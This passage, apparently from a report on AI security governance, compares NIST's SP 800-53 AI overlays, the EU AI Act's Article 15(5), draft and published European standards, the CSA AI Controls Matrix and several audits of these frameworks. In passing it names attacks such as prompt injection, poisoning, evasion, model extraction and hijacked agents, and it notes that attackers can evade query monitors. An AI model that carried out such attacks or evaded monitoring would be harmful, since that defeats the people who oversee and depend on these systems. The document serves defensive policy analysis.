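A filled cell can also hide a gap between two organisations. Kressel and colleagues point out that when an agency uses an outside AI service, the agency and the provider usually share responsibility for a control. An agency might list system monitoring as in place because the provider monitors its servers, while the provider assumes that the agency is watching what its own employees and agents do. SAFE-AI tells agencies to work out exactly who does which part, but the table has no column for recording this.

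Empty cells don't always indicate a gap. The evasion row and both prompt injection rows have nothing under models, although adversarial training and other changes to a model are among the main defences. SAFE-AI requires an organisation to address a risk in only one of the four parts. It also defines data as covering only training and tuning, so an email or image that reaches a finished model has no obvious column. This may be why most controls for such inputs are under the platform.

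### NIST's overlays

In August 2025 NIST announced its own project, a series of overlays that adapt the catalogue to AI systems. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, the idea came from a workshop on a related document, the Cyber AI Profile, where participants' feedback led NIST to plan guidelines that focus on implementation.

The planned series has an introductory volume on method, numbered NISTIR 8605, and four volumes of overlays:

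- 8605A: using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- 8605B: adapting and using generative AI
- 8605C: controls for AI developers
- 8605D: using one or more AI agents

In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an outline of the first two documents. NIST's method is to map the attacks and defences in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning to SP 800-53 controls, identify the controls that an organisation should already have, and then tailor the controls to particular uses. Each entry lists the identifiers of the attacks it addresses, so a reader can trace a control to a threat.

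NIST assumes that the organisation has implemented the moderate baseline. This keeps the overlay short and focused on what AI changes. But a private company that has never followed SP 800-53 could adopt the overlay and still lack the baseline controls. NIST asked reviewers for alternatives and plans to revisit the assumption.

The predictive AI volume covers two examples. In one, a model analyses sensor data to predict when equipment will fail. In the other, a model scans job applicants' CVs to predict who will succeed. Both examples include models that run on the organisation's own computers and models that run in the cloud. The examples differ in their exposure to outsiders, since the sensor data are private but anyone can submit a CV.

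The outline works out 11 controls in detail. Five are in the moderate baseline: least privilege, baseline configuration, impact analyses, vulnerability scanning and automated monitoring. The other six are outside it:

- SA-11(02): threat modelling and vulnerability analysis by developers
- SA-15(01): quality metrics for development
- SA-15(08): reuse of information about threats and vulnerabilities
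- SC-05(03): detecting and monitoring denial of service
- SC-07(10): preventing exfiltration, which means stopping information from leaving the system
- SI-03(08): detecting unauthorised commands

The numbers in brackets mark enhancements, which add to a basic control. An organisation that follows the moderate baseline would, for instance, have the basic controls for monitoring and malicious code but might never have considered these enhancements. The baseline alone is therefore not enough in NIST's view, even for predictive models.

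The proportion of six out of 11 may not hold in the finished overlay, because NIST chose the 11 as illustrations. NIST also names 48 more candidates, several of which correspond to defences discussed earlier, including provenance, output filtering and differential privacy. The catalogue contains more relevant material than a reader of the baselines would expect.

None of the six controls outside the baseline is among SAFE-AI's 100, although three of them appear in an appendix that reproduces an older overlay for especially valuable government systems. Of the 22 controls that SAFE-AI adds to the moderate baseline, only penetration testing and provenance are among NIST's 11 examples or 48 candidates. The lists differ partly because SAFE-AI covers every kind of AI and NIST's outline covers only predictive models. Still, two teams of specialists started from the same catalogue and chose very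 different additions, so an organisation has reason to doubt that either list is complete.

### What tailoring adds to three controls

NIST can tailor a control by changing its requirement, setting a value that the catalogue leaves to the organisation, or expanding the discussion that explains it. The outline expands the discussion for all 11 controls but changes no requirements. It suggests a value for only one control, vulnerability scanning. Under the suggested schedule, which an assessor could check, an organisation scans when it deploys a system, after any significant change to the model, and at intervals based on risk.

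Most of the other additions are harder to check. The table shows three that concern attacks discussed in earlier sections.

| Control | What the tailoring adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SI-04(02), automated monitoring | Monitor the training data, the algorithms and all use of the deployed model | How to recognise poisoning, evasion or extraction |
| SC-07(10), preventing exfiltration | Treat information revealed through normal use as something to protect | Which "additional protections" to use |
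| SI-03(08), detecting unauthorised commands | Check incoming data for system commands at every point of access | How to recognise harmful input that contains no command |

An organisation could previously have claimed to meet **SI-04(02)** by monitoring only its servers and network. The new discussion makes clear that monitoring should also cover the datasets and all activity involving the model, including responses outside the expected range.

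The discussion states that "automated methods identify attempts to subvert the model" but names no method. Such attempts are hard to identify because attackers can evade the query monitors described earlier and distillers can disguise their questions. The discussion sets no detection rate or limit on false alarms, so a tool that missed most attacks could satisfy it. It covers poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract information, yet the entry gives only one attack identifier, which suggests that the mapping is unfinished.

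NIST plans to examine how logging and monitoring should change for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It may then update its general guidance on managing logs to cover telemetry, provenance and evidence for investigators. Until then, organisations have a control that calls for monitoring the model but little official advice on how to do it.

In **SC-07(10)**, NIST extends exfiltration beyond its usual meaning of copying files out of a network. The term also covers information about a model or its training data that leaks "as a function of application usage", meaning through the model's answers. This closes part of the gap that conventional boundary protection leaves, because an organisation can no longer assume that traffic through an approved interface is harmless.

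The discussion calls for additional protections but doesn't identify them. It suggests testing for places where an attacker could introduce data into the model to extract more of its training data. It explains that an attacker who already knows part of a record can extract more of the rest. The frequency of testing depends on how sensitive the data are and how important the system is. This test is a reasonable start for leaks of training data, but it would not detect someone collecting ordinary answers to train a rival model.

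For **SI-03(08)**, NIST recommends that software check incoming data for system commands, much as existing tools identify SQL injection. Even a command that could never run is worth detecting, because an attacker may send it to see how the system responds and use the response to refine the attack.

The outline concerns predictive models, which do not follow instructions, so it does not matter that this comparison would be a poor guide to prompt injection. The comparison works well for the equipment example, because sensor readings are numbers in a known range and a command among them is clearly out of place. In the hiring example, checking CVs for commands would help protect the database and other software around the model.

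Software that looks for commands in a CV would do less to protect the model's prediction. An applicant might learn which words raise the model's score and fill a CV with them. This is evasion, and the CV would contain no command for the software to find.

The controls the employer needs also depend on the type of model. If the employer's tool used a language model, a hidden instruction like the one in the National Cyber Security Centre's CV example might work, and a search for system commands would probably miss it. The employer would then need NIST's generative AI overlay, which comes later in the series. NIST expects organisations with several types of AI to combine overlays, but they first have to know what kind of model is inside a product they have bought.

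NIST's guidance is more specific where AI resembles ordinary software. For least privilege, it suggests giving each training pipeline, monitoring agent and service that runs a model its own identity, and limiting service accounts to particular datasets and models. For baseline configuration, it includes the model and data pipeline among the components an organisation should track. Engineers know how to do these things. Better drafting alone would not fix the vaguer entries, because they mostly concern attacks for which researchers have not found a reliable defence.

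### Delays and a new name

The project is behind schedule. NIST hoped to issue the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the target for NISTIR 8605 and 8605A to the third quarter of that fiscal year, April to June 2026, with the whole series to be finished in 2027 if resources allowed. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only the January outline and no draft of either document when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026.

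The update renamed the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) the Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because an executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* also reports this change in terminology. The list of planned uses is the same, and documents published before the change keep their old titles.

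EchoLeak and the malicious Postmark tool involved a generative assistant and agents, which belong to volumes 8605B and 8605D. NIST planned to release these after the volume on predictive AI, so organisations may wait a long time for official controls against prompt injection or hijacked agents.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a separate, more general NIST project. It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which describes results an organisation should achieve, whereas SP 800-53 lists safeguards for achieving them. NIST published an initial preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and invited comments until 30 January 2026.

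The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft goes through the framework's six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and proposes a planning priority from 1 to 3 for each intended result. An organisation could use these priorities to decide what to work on first, then turn to the overlays for specific controls.

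The Profile is not binding, but Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators, federal agencies and people suing a company could come to use it to judge whether the company took reasonable care. If so, organisations will have a strong incentive to show that they follow it, which is easier than showing that their defences work.

### The case for extending an old catalogue

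NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains why the agency is building on SP 800-53 rather than writing a new catalogue for AI. Many organisations already use the SP 800-53 controls and have processes for planning and assessing them, and the security of an AI system depends heavily on the computers it runs on. Pillitteri and Vassilev add that assessors can keep using the existing guidelines for checking each control. They expect the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for other software.

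The cases in earlier sections partly support this argument. A firewall would have kept attackers out of the exposed Ray clusters, and a stolen Hugging Face token is dangerous for much the same reasons as any other stolen credential. Ignoring ordinary controls while waiting for special ones would be a mistake.

The catalogue also has legal force that a new document would lack. Federal agencies and many of their contractors have to follow it. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that procurement rules and FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, require contractors to implement SP 800-53. An overlay could therefore reach many organisations through their existing contracts.

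However, Kressel and colleagues warn that assessors who base their criteria on conventional systems may overlook threats specific to AI. For example, an assessor used to checking input validation on web forms may accept the same kind of evidence for a language model. Even specialists trying to prevent this mistake can easily make it, as SAFE-AI does when it suggests hashes as evidence that training data has not been tampered with.

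Extending the catalogue would work better if NIST changed some requirements as well as the discussion text that accompanies them. For automated monitoring, it could require an organisation to set a minimum detection rate and a maximum number of false alerts, and to measure both with test attacks. Assessors could keep their existing process but would check measured results instead of a description. NIST has also asked reviewers whether the overlay needs controls that SP 800-53 does not contain.

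## Control lists written for AI in Europe and in industry

NIST is adapting an older catalogue, SP 800-53, to AI. European lawmakers and standards bodies, and an industry group, the Cloud Security Alliance, have written lists specifically for AI. These lists name attacks such as data poisoning, which a reader of SP 800-53 has to infer from general controls. Defining adequate protection against these attacks is much harder than naming them.

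### What Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Article 15 covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Its fifth paragraph requires these systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. The provider's technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. For weaknesses specific to AI, they must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

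- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples, or evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

A provider cannot assume that preventive measures are enough, because the paragraph lists detection separately. The words "where appropriate" apply to the measures, not to the basic duty of resilience. For example, a manufacturer that trains a model only on its own sensor readings might argue that it doesn't need to check for poisoned web pages, but its system would still have to be resilient. Some flexibility is reasonable because no single measure suits every model, but it means that the provider makes the first decision about which measures to omit.

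Prompt injection is not on the AI Act's list. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025), before most people had heard of the attack. The general duty could still cover it, because an injected instruction alters a system's outputs. Copying a model, by contrast, leaves the original's use, outputs and performance unchanged, so it seems to be covered only as a confidentiality attack.

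Article 15 also applies only to high-risk systems. A malware scanner or a workplace assistant would probably not qualify in ordinary use, so the article would have done little to protect customers of Cylance or Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### New dates and a missing standard

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, set two later dates:

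- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, toys and lifts

The Act applies to a system that was on the market before the Act's application date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer could therefore keep using an older hiring tool that never has to meet Article 15.

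The delay was partly because the supporting standards were late. When the EU's Official Journal cites a standard written for the Act, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The deadline for these standards moved from April 2025 to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the European Union. The first citation came that autumn, but Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that it was for a standard on quality management, which supports Article 17. The new compliance dates are fixed, so providers will have to meet Article 15 even if its cybersecurity standard is not ready.

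That standard is the draft prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, sent it out for comment in May 2026, and the German public could respond until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The listed publication date is 12 January 2027.

Some of those comments may not affect the first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure for AI standards that allows a positive response to the consultation to replace the final vote. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

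### What the draft standard adds

The draft has 25 separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five problems in Article 15(5). "Control" here means a measure that limits the consequences of an attack over time, which is narrower than its meaning in SP 800-53.

CEN-CENELEC's definitions settle some questions that the Act leaves open. They classify model extraction as a confidentiality attack, even when it relies on answers that anyone can observe. Google's threat analysts, by contrast, wrote that extraction does not threaten the confidentiality of AI services. The definition of data poisoning covers data that a system retrieves while in use, so the EchoLeak email might count as both poisoning and indirect prompt injection. CEN-CENELEC also defines prompt injection, but it covers threats to generative AI in a single clause of about a page, compared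 with roughly two or three pages for each of the five listed problems.

The draft also has a chapter on testing, with clauses on resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality and red-teaming (having testers act as attackers). One clause covers how much testers should assume the attacker knows, since a defence may fail against someone who has studied it.

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. That would be an advance on NIST's outline, which mostly describes what to monitor but not how well to monitor it. But the draft's clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long. A provider may also use an alternative to a technique that is not reasonably attainable, if it documents its reasons.

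The draft does not cover conventional security. A company could apply every clause to its model and still leave a Ray cluster open to the internet, so it would also need a catalogue of conventional security controls.

The draft adapts its definition of data poisoning from ISO/IEC 27090, a forthcoming international standard on security threats specific to AI systems. In May 2026 CEN-CENELEC still cited ISO/IEC 27090 as a Draft International Standard, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote. The standard is meant to help organisations understand, detect and reduce these threats. Because it offers guidance rather than requirements, an auditor could use it to interpret another standard but could not fail a company for departing from that guidance.

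### ETSI EN 304 223

Europe already has one finished standard on AI security, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223). ETSI, one of Europe's three official standards bodies, adopted it on 8 December 2025. The standard applies to AI systems generally, except those that academics build only for research and will not deploy. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces it to earlier British and American guidelines and a UK government code of practice.

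The standard has 13 principles, divided into 72 numbered provisions. Most provisions assign a task to developers, the operators who deploy a system, or the custodians of its data. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Following the standard is voluntary, but an organisation that claims to meet it must satisfy every requirement. The table counts a provision as mandatory if any part of it contains "shall".

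| Principle | Provisions | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise awareness of threats | 5 | 4 |
| 2. Design for security | 9 | 8 |
| 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 7 | 5 |
| 4. Enable human responsibility | 5 | 1 |
| 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 7 | 6 |
| 6. Secure the infrastructure | 6 | 5 |
| 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 6 |
| 8. Document data, models and prompts | 6 | 3 |
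| 9. Test and evaluate | 6 | 2 |
| 10. Communicate with users | 5 | 4 |
| 11. Maintain updates and patches | 4 | 2 |
| 12. Monitor behaviour | 4 | 1 |
| 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 2 |

Of the 72 provisions, 49 are mandatory. The recommendations are concentrated in human responsibility, testing and monitoring. All six supply chain provisions are mandatory, but only one of the four on monitoring is.

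That one requires operators to log system and user actions to investigate incidents, fix vulnerabilities and show compliance. The other three recommend analysing the logs for anomalies, watching the model's internal states where useful, and tracking performance over time. An operator could therefore meet the standard by keeping complete logs that nobody reads, and unread logs would not have exposed the postmark-mcp attack.

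Developers also have to keep an audit trail of how the system operates and how its models, datasets and prompts are managed. But logging changes to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to a model, is only recommended. The monitoring principle also does not specify which details to log, such as the arguments of tool calls.

The ETSI standard says that developers are likely to discover poisoned public data only after training, "if at all". It therefore requires them to document where the data came from and how they used it, and recommends recording the web address and time of collection. Like other provenance records, these help mainly after someone has reported an attack.

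The introduction names indirect prompt injection as a risk, but none of the 72 provisions mentions it. The closest provisions require checking and sanitising inputs and giving an AI system only the permissions it needs.

### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is much longer. It has 243 control objectives in 18 domains, whose titles appear in Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3 — SP 800-53 Coverage*. The alliance's *AICM Machine Readable Bundle (JSON/YAML/OSCAL)* (2026) packages the matrix with a security questionnaire, implementation guidelines and mappings to other frameworks.

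Most of the matrix covers conventional matters such as encryption keys, screen locks and cabling. It has 46 more objectives than the alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix. Thirteen of the additions form a new domain on model security, and others cover topics such as agents, prompts, bias and explainability.

The table compares how the three published lists treat the attacks discussed in earlier sections. The last column gives the titles of the most relevant objectives.

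| Attack | Article 15(5) | ETSI EN 304 223 | AI Controls Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Named | Design systems to withstand it | Robustness against Adversarial Attack |
| Poisoning | Named | Check data; document public sources | Data Poisoning Prevention & Detection |
| Malicious model files | Not named | Follow secure supply chain processes | Model Artifact Scanning; Secure Model Format |
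| Copying a model | Covered as a confidentiality attack | Control access through the API | API Security |
| Prompt injection | Not named | Check and sanitise inputs | Malware and Malicious Instructions Protection |
| Hijacked agents | Not named | Limit permissions; log actions | Agents Security Boundaries; Agent Access Restriction |

The matrix is the only one of the three with objectives specifically for agents. Its greater length is useful here, but a company could complete hundreds of conventional items before reaching the few that address its main risk.

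### Comparing the matrix with SP 800-53

An organisation can look for gaps in one control list by comparing it with another. The security design website Open Security Architecture lists the closest SP 800-53 controls for each objective in the AI Controls Matrix, along with what those controls cover and what they leave out.

Some objectives match almost exactly. "Clock Synchronization", for example, corresponds to AU-08, which covers time stamps. For "Open Model Risk Assessment", the site lists controls for buying products, using outside services and assessing risk, but none specific to validating a pre-trained model. A company that follows SP 800-53 could therefore add a check on every model it downloads.

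The site also scores how well SP 800-53 covers each objective:

- full coverage (85 to 100 per cent): 37 objectives
- substantial (65 to 84 per cent): 161
- partial (40 to 64 per cent): 43
- weak (below 40 per cent): 2

The scores average 74.4 per cent and measure coverage, not effectiveness. The site attributes them to experts but names none. It calls them an "informed estimate" and advises readers to have qualified assessors check them. There is no second set of scores to show how closely two assessors would agree.

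Even if every score were right, the average would be a poor measure of the worst gaps. If SP 800-53 gained perfect controls for the two weak objectives, each of their scores would rise by at most 99 points, and the average would rise by at most 198 ÷ 243, or about 0.8 of a point. The change would be just as small if one of those objectives were a company's only protection against its most likely attack.

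The average also depends on how much conventional material a list contains. Using the same method, Open Security Architecture's *CSA Cloud Controls Matrix v4 — SP 800-53 Coverage* gives an average of 77.8 per cent for the older matrix's 197 objectives. If these had kept that average in the AI matrix, the 46 additions would have to average:

(243 × 74.4 − 197 × 77.8) ÷ 46 ≈ 60 per cent

The true figure for the additions is probably higher, because the site seems to have lowered its scores for many of the older objectives. It rated 71 objectives as fully covered in the cloud matrix, but only 37 in the whole AI matrix. A reader who saw only the two averages might still conclude that AI made almost no difference.

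Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 — SP 800-53 Coverage* examines how well SP 800-53 covers a standard for managing AI. It reports average coverage of 53.0 per cent, with eight of 37 clauses rated weak. Not all of that shortfall concerns attackers, because a standard about responsible AI includes requirements that there is little reason to put in a security catalogue. The same is true of the ethics committee in the AI matrix.

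The site's written explanations are more informative than its scores. The starkest are in the model security domain where, according to the site, SP 800-53 has no equivalent to a model register and no controls for adversarial machine learning. The site also describes the catalogue's monitoring controls as focused on infrastructure, which is consistent with the trouble ordinary monitoring had with the attacks described earlier.

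Other explanations are wrong or incomplete. The site states that NIST does not address privacy techniques such as differential privacy, but SP 800-53 has an enhancement for differential privacy, SI-19(06). The explanation for "Input Validation" omits SI-10, the SP 800-53 control for input validation.

A more serious problem is that many explanations don't match their titles:

- "Data Poisoning Prevention & Detection" has an explanation about managing synthetic data.
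- "Robustness against Adversarial Attack / Model Hardening" has one about who can access a model.
- "Guardrails" has one about threat intelligence.
- "Secure Model Format" has one about measuring a model's risk.

In the model security domain, only one of the 13 explanations, the one for "Open Model Risk Assessment", clearly fits its title. The site may have compared SP 800-53 with wording that differs from the current matrix. Its score for data poisoning probably measures something else, and the mismatches are concentrated among the objectives that are new for AI. The count of two weak objectives is therefore unreliable. The comparison can still suggest where to look, but an organisation would have to read both lists before concluding that there is a gap. Comparing the lists would also miss any measure that neither contains.

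### What an auditor could check

An auditor needs requirements specific enough to show when a company has failed them. The "Secure Model Format" control in the AI Controls Matrix nearly meets this standard. If the company takes it to mean that model files must not be able to run code, the auditor can list the files and record a failure if any of them is a pickle file. The check is also worthwhile because it would have kept out the nullifAI models.

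ETSI's provision 5.2.2-2 requires a developer that offers an API to outsiders to apply controls that mitigate attacks through it, such as a rate limit. An auditor could confirm in a few minutes that a limit exists, but not that it mitigates anything. A campaign spread over thousands of accounts, like those against Claude, could stay within the limit. The provision contains no target, though ETSI's companion specification on assessing conformity may help auditors decide what evidence to accept.

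Another ETSI provision, 5.2.4-1.2, is far easier to check. It requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they share, which an auditor can recompute and compare. But a company that chose its measures by how easily it could prove them would meet this provision without learning anything about backdoors.

Article 15(5) is the hardest of the three to audit. If the provider of a hiring tool has to show that it can detect data poisoning, the auditor must first decide whether detection is appropriate for this tool, and then whether the provider's measure is good enough. CEN-CENELEC's draft defines detection as a measure "intended to identify" an attack, so even a poor filter would fit the definition.

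A test that the auditor could repeat would give a clear answer. For example, the provider could hide 100 poisoned CVs in its training data and require the filter to find at least 90 while flagging no more than 1 per cent of the genuine ones. A filter that passed might still miss a new kind of poisoning. But if the final standard leaves these thresholds to the provider, the auditor can check only whether the provider met its own target.

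## Auditing frameworks and testing controls to find gaps

Researchers at the University of Guelph in Canada audited the wording of a standard, looking for passages that would leave an organisation exposed even if it did everything the standard recommends. An auditor normally takes the wording as given and checks whether a company has followed it.

### The Guelph audit

For *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), Madhavan and colleagues at Guelph examined three documents:

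- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance on managing all kinds of risk from AI
- the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator
- the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a checklist on matters such as human oversight, privacy and fairness

Five researchers read each document line by line, at first independently. They recorded every recommendation that could compromise security if an organisation implemented it as written, and discarded any they could not agree on. They then assigned each remaining concern to one of four root causes: an under-defined process, an ambiguous specification, a data vulnerability or an unenforceable control. For example, the AI RMF refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, and the ICO's toolkit suggests that organisations map where their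 data goes but does not require it.

The researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They scored 0.88 on the NIST document, 0.84 on the ICO's and 0.90 on ALTAI. Because five people can agree and still be wrong, the team also asked four outside experts to review a sample weighted towards the most serious concerns. The team kept a concern if at least three of the four experts accepted it. It dropped 12 concerns, nine of them from the NIST document.

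That left 136 concerns, most of which were classified as under-defined processes or ambiguous specifications. The experts spent only about an hour each on the review, so many of the 136 rest on the original five researchers' judgement.

### Scoring a concern

The team rated the probability of each concern from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent) and its severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic). The risk score (RS) is the product of the two:

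RS = probability × severity

Suppose the auditors thought that the ICO's optional data mapping was likely to cause harm (4) and that the harm would be critical (3). The risk score would be 4 × 3 = 12 out of 20, which counts as high risk. If they had chosen "frequent" (5) instead of "likely", the score would be 15 and the risk extremely high.

Madhavan and colleagues combine the scores into four metrics:

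- **Risk Severity Index (RSI)** is the average risk score, or ΣRS ÷ n for n concerns. The ICO's 30 concerns average 10.10, for a total of about 303.
- **Root Cause Vulnerability Score (RCVS)** is one root cause's share of that total. The example would add 12 ÷ 303, or about 4 percentage points, to the share for data vulnerabilities.
- **Attack Vector Potential Index (AVPI)** multiplies each root cause's share of the concerns by its RCVS and adds the results.
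- **Compliance-Security Gap Percentage (CSGP)** is the number of concerns rated high or extremely high, divided by the number of all concerns, times 100.

| Document | Concerns | RSI | AVPI | CSGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | 78 | 10.54 | 0.29 | 69.23% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 10.10 | 0.30 | 80.00% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 9.21 | 0.51 | 75.00% |

The audit's summary says that the NIST framework leaves 69.23 per cent of identified risks "unaddressed". By the team's own formula, this is the percentage of the auditors' concerns that they rated as high or extremely high risk (54 of 78), not the percentage of the risks a framework ought to address. The other 24 concerns are just as unaddressed, but less serious. A document whose only flaw was serious would score 100 per cent, which is worse than the 50 per cent for a document with 50 serious flaws and 50 trivial ones.

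The figure also varies within the paper. The breakdown by risk level gives 49 serious concerns out of 78, or 62.8 per cent, but the discussion gives 56.41 per cent. This may be partly because a likely concern of moderate severity is high risk under the team's formula but medium risk in the appendix's risk matrix.

The AVPI has a different problem. If the average risk score is about the same for each root cause, the index is roughly the sum of the squares of each cause's share of the concerns. That sum is 0.29, 0.30 and 0.51 for the three documents, which exactly matches the published values. The index therefore measures how unevenly the concerns are spread across root causes, so a document with one trivial concern would get the maximum score of 1. ALTAI scores worst because 19 of its 28 concerns have the same cause.

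The average RCVS is always 1 divided by the number of root causes, because the shares add up to 1. ALTAI averaged 0.33 and the other two 0.25 because ALTAI's concerns had three causes and the others' had four. The paper also treats this difference as a sign of concentrated weakness in ALTAI, which the calculation doesn't support.

The list of concerns is therefore more useful than the metrics. A standards body could use the list to decide, for instance, whether to define "acceptable limits".

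### Whether these documents should be judged as security standards

Madhavan and colleagues point out the missing security controls in the three documents because, they say, many organisations use the documents as security guides and assume that compliance will protect them. None of the three was written as a security standard, and Madhavan and colleagues do not claim that they fail at their original purposes.

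This is a good reason to warn those organisations, but the audit did not measure how many there are. Its figure of 136 is also too high as a count of security gaps, because it includes problems that have little to do with attackers. Some of the ALTAI concerns are about users who may not realise they are dealing with an AI system, and the examples of possible consequences include a biased recruiting tool and a fatal self-driving car accident.

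Some of the vagueness is also deliberate. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the AI RMF as intentionally focused on outcomes, so that organisations can choose evidence and controls that suit their sector. For example, a hospital probably shouldn't have the same acceptable limits as a games company.

Because of this flexibility, two assessors can look at the same evidence and reach different conclusions. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) criticizes the AI RMF and the UK National Cyber Security Centre's machine learning principles for this, since neither defines a way to turn evidence into reproducible security results. It proposes executable rules, which would make assessments consistent, although a bad rule would produce the same error each time it was applied.

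Auditors using the Guelph method can flag only text that appears in a document. If a document never mentions prompt injection, they have no line to mark as ambiguous. The team acknowledges that it did not account for concerns it had missed, and that it assumed organisations would implement each document perfectly and in isolation.

### Checking policies with a language model

An organisation can also audit its own security policies against a catalogue of controls. The policies might run to hundreds of pages and the catalogue might list about a thousand controls, so a full comparison by hand is slow. Saha and Shukla (2026), in *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, tested whether language models could make this comparison.

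One study compared the policies of two unnamed organisations, about 80,000 words each, with 1,007 controls and enhancements from SP 800-53. Two security researchers independently judged whether the policies covered each control fully, partly or not at all, then settled their disagreements. They found that the first organisation's policies fully covered only 11 per cent of the controls, and the second's only 13 per cent. Few organisations need every control in the catalogue, so these figures don't mean that either organisation was careless.

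The automated system, called PACE, first searches the policies for passages relevant to a control. A language model then judges whether those passages are sufficient, and if not, a further step identifies what is missing. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the eight models tested, PACE agreed with the researchers on 90.67 per cent of controls at the first organisation and 84.91 per cent at the second. When the same model received the policies without a separate search, agreement fell to between 50 and 55 per cent.

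The best model mostly confused neighbouring categories, such as full and partial coverage. A policy might require regular reviews of user accounts, for example, but not say who does them or how often. The human reviewers also disagreed most about such cases. If the model marks this policy as complete, the organisation may never notice the gap, whereas wrongly marking a complete policy as partial only takes up some of a reviewer's time.

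Smaller models that can run on an organisation's own computers did much worse. At the first organisation, always answering "not covered" would have matched the researchers' answers 47 per cent of the time, and two of the four smaller models matched them less often than that. This matters because security policies are sensitive, and some organisations will not want to send them to an outside provider. All eight models are now old, so newer ones may do better.

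Reviewers gave the system's descriptions of missing elements average scores of 4.3 and 4.1 out of 5, but its recommendations only 3.7 and 3.5. Saha and Shukla recommend leaving the final decision to a person and testing the system on each organisation's policies before using it there.

Even a perfect version of the system would assess only written policies. A company could have an excellent policy on monitoring and still not collect the email delivery log that would have exposed postmark-mcp. The system's questions also come from SP 800-53, so it cannot find gaps in that catalogue.

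### Counting the records that could reveal an attack

Another approach is to count the kinds of record that could reveal each attack technique, because detective controls rely on this evidence. MITRE ATT&CK, the conventional counterpart of ATLAS, lists these records as "data sources", such as network traffic or the log of programs a computer has run. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) counts the data sources for 333 techniques associated with attackers who target healthcare.

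| Stage of an attack | Average data sources per technique |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (gathering information about the victim) | 0.67 |
| Resource development (obtaining tools and accounts) | 1.59 |
| Initial access | 3.25 |
| Impact (such as encrypting files for ransom) | 4.45 |
| Exfiltration | 5.00 |

Rahi and colleagues conclude that guidance on detection is weakest in the early stages, where they believe attackers now focus. The count can help a security team decide where to look first, and anyone can repeat it because the data are public.

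But the count covers the data sources ATT&CK lists, which may differ from what a hospital records. A hospital that collects none of the five sources listed for a technique will see nothing, while another may catch the technique reliably with one. A low count also doesn't always indicate a gap that can be fixed, because attackers often do reconnaissance and buy tools outside the victim's network, where the victim can't record the activity.

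The study also extends its findings to AI systems in hospitals, using 33 links that MITRE has published between ATT&CK and ATLAS techniques. Rahi and colleagues argue that hospitals need no separate AI programme to detect the highest-priority conventional techniques, although they still need controls for the integrity of models and data. This is reasonable for a stolen password that gives access to a model, but conventional detection would not help with poisoned training data, since a log of network traffic would show an ordinary download.

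### Testing controls by running attacks

The methods so far examine documents and lists. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), there are no agreed procedures for auditing AI security, and risks such as distillation and data poisoning do not fit existing audit procedures. Attacking a control is a more direct way to find out whether it works.

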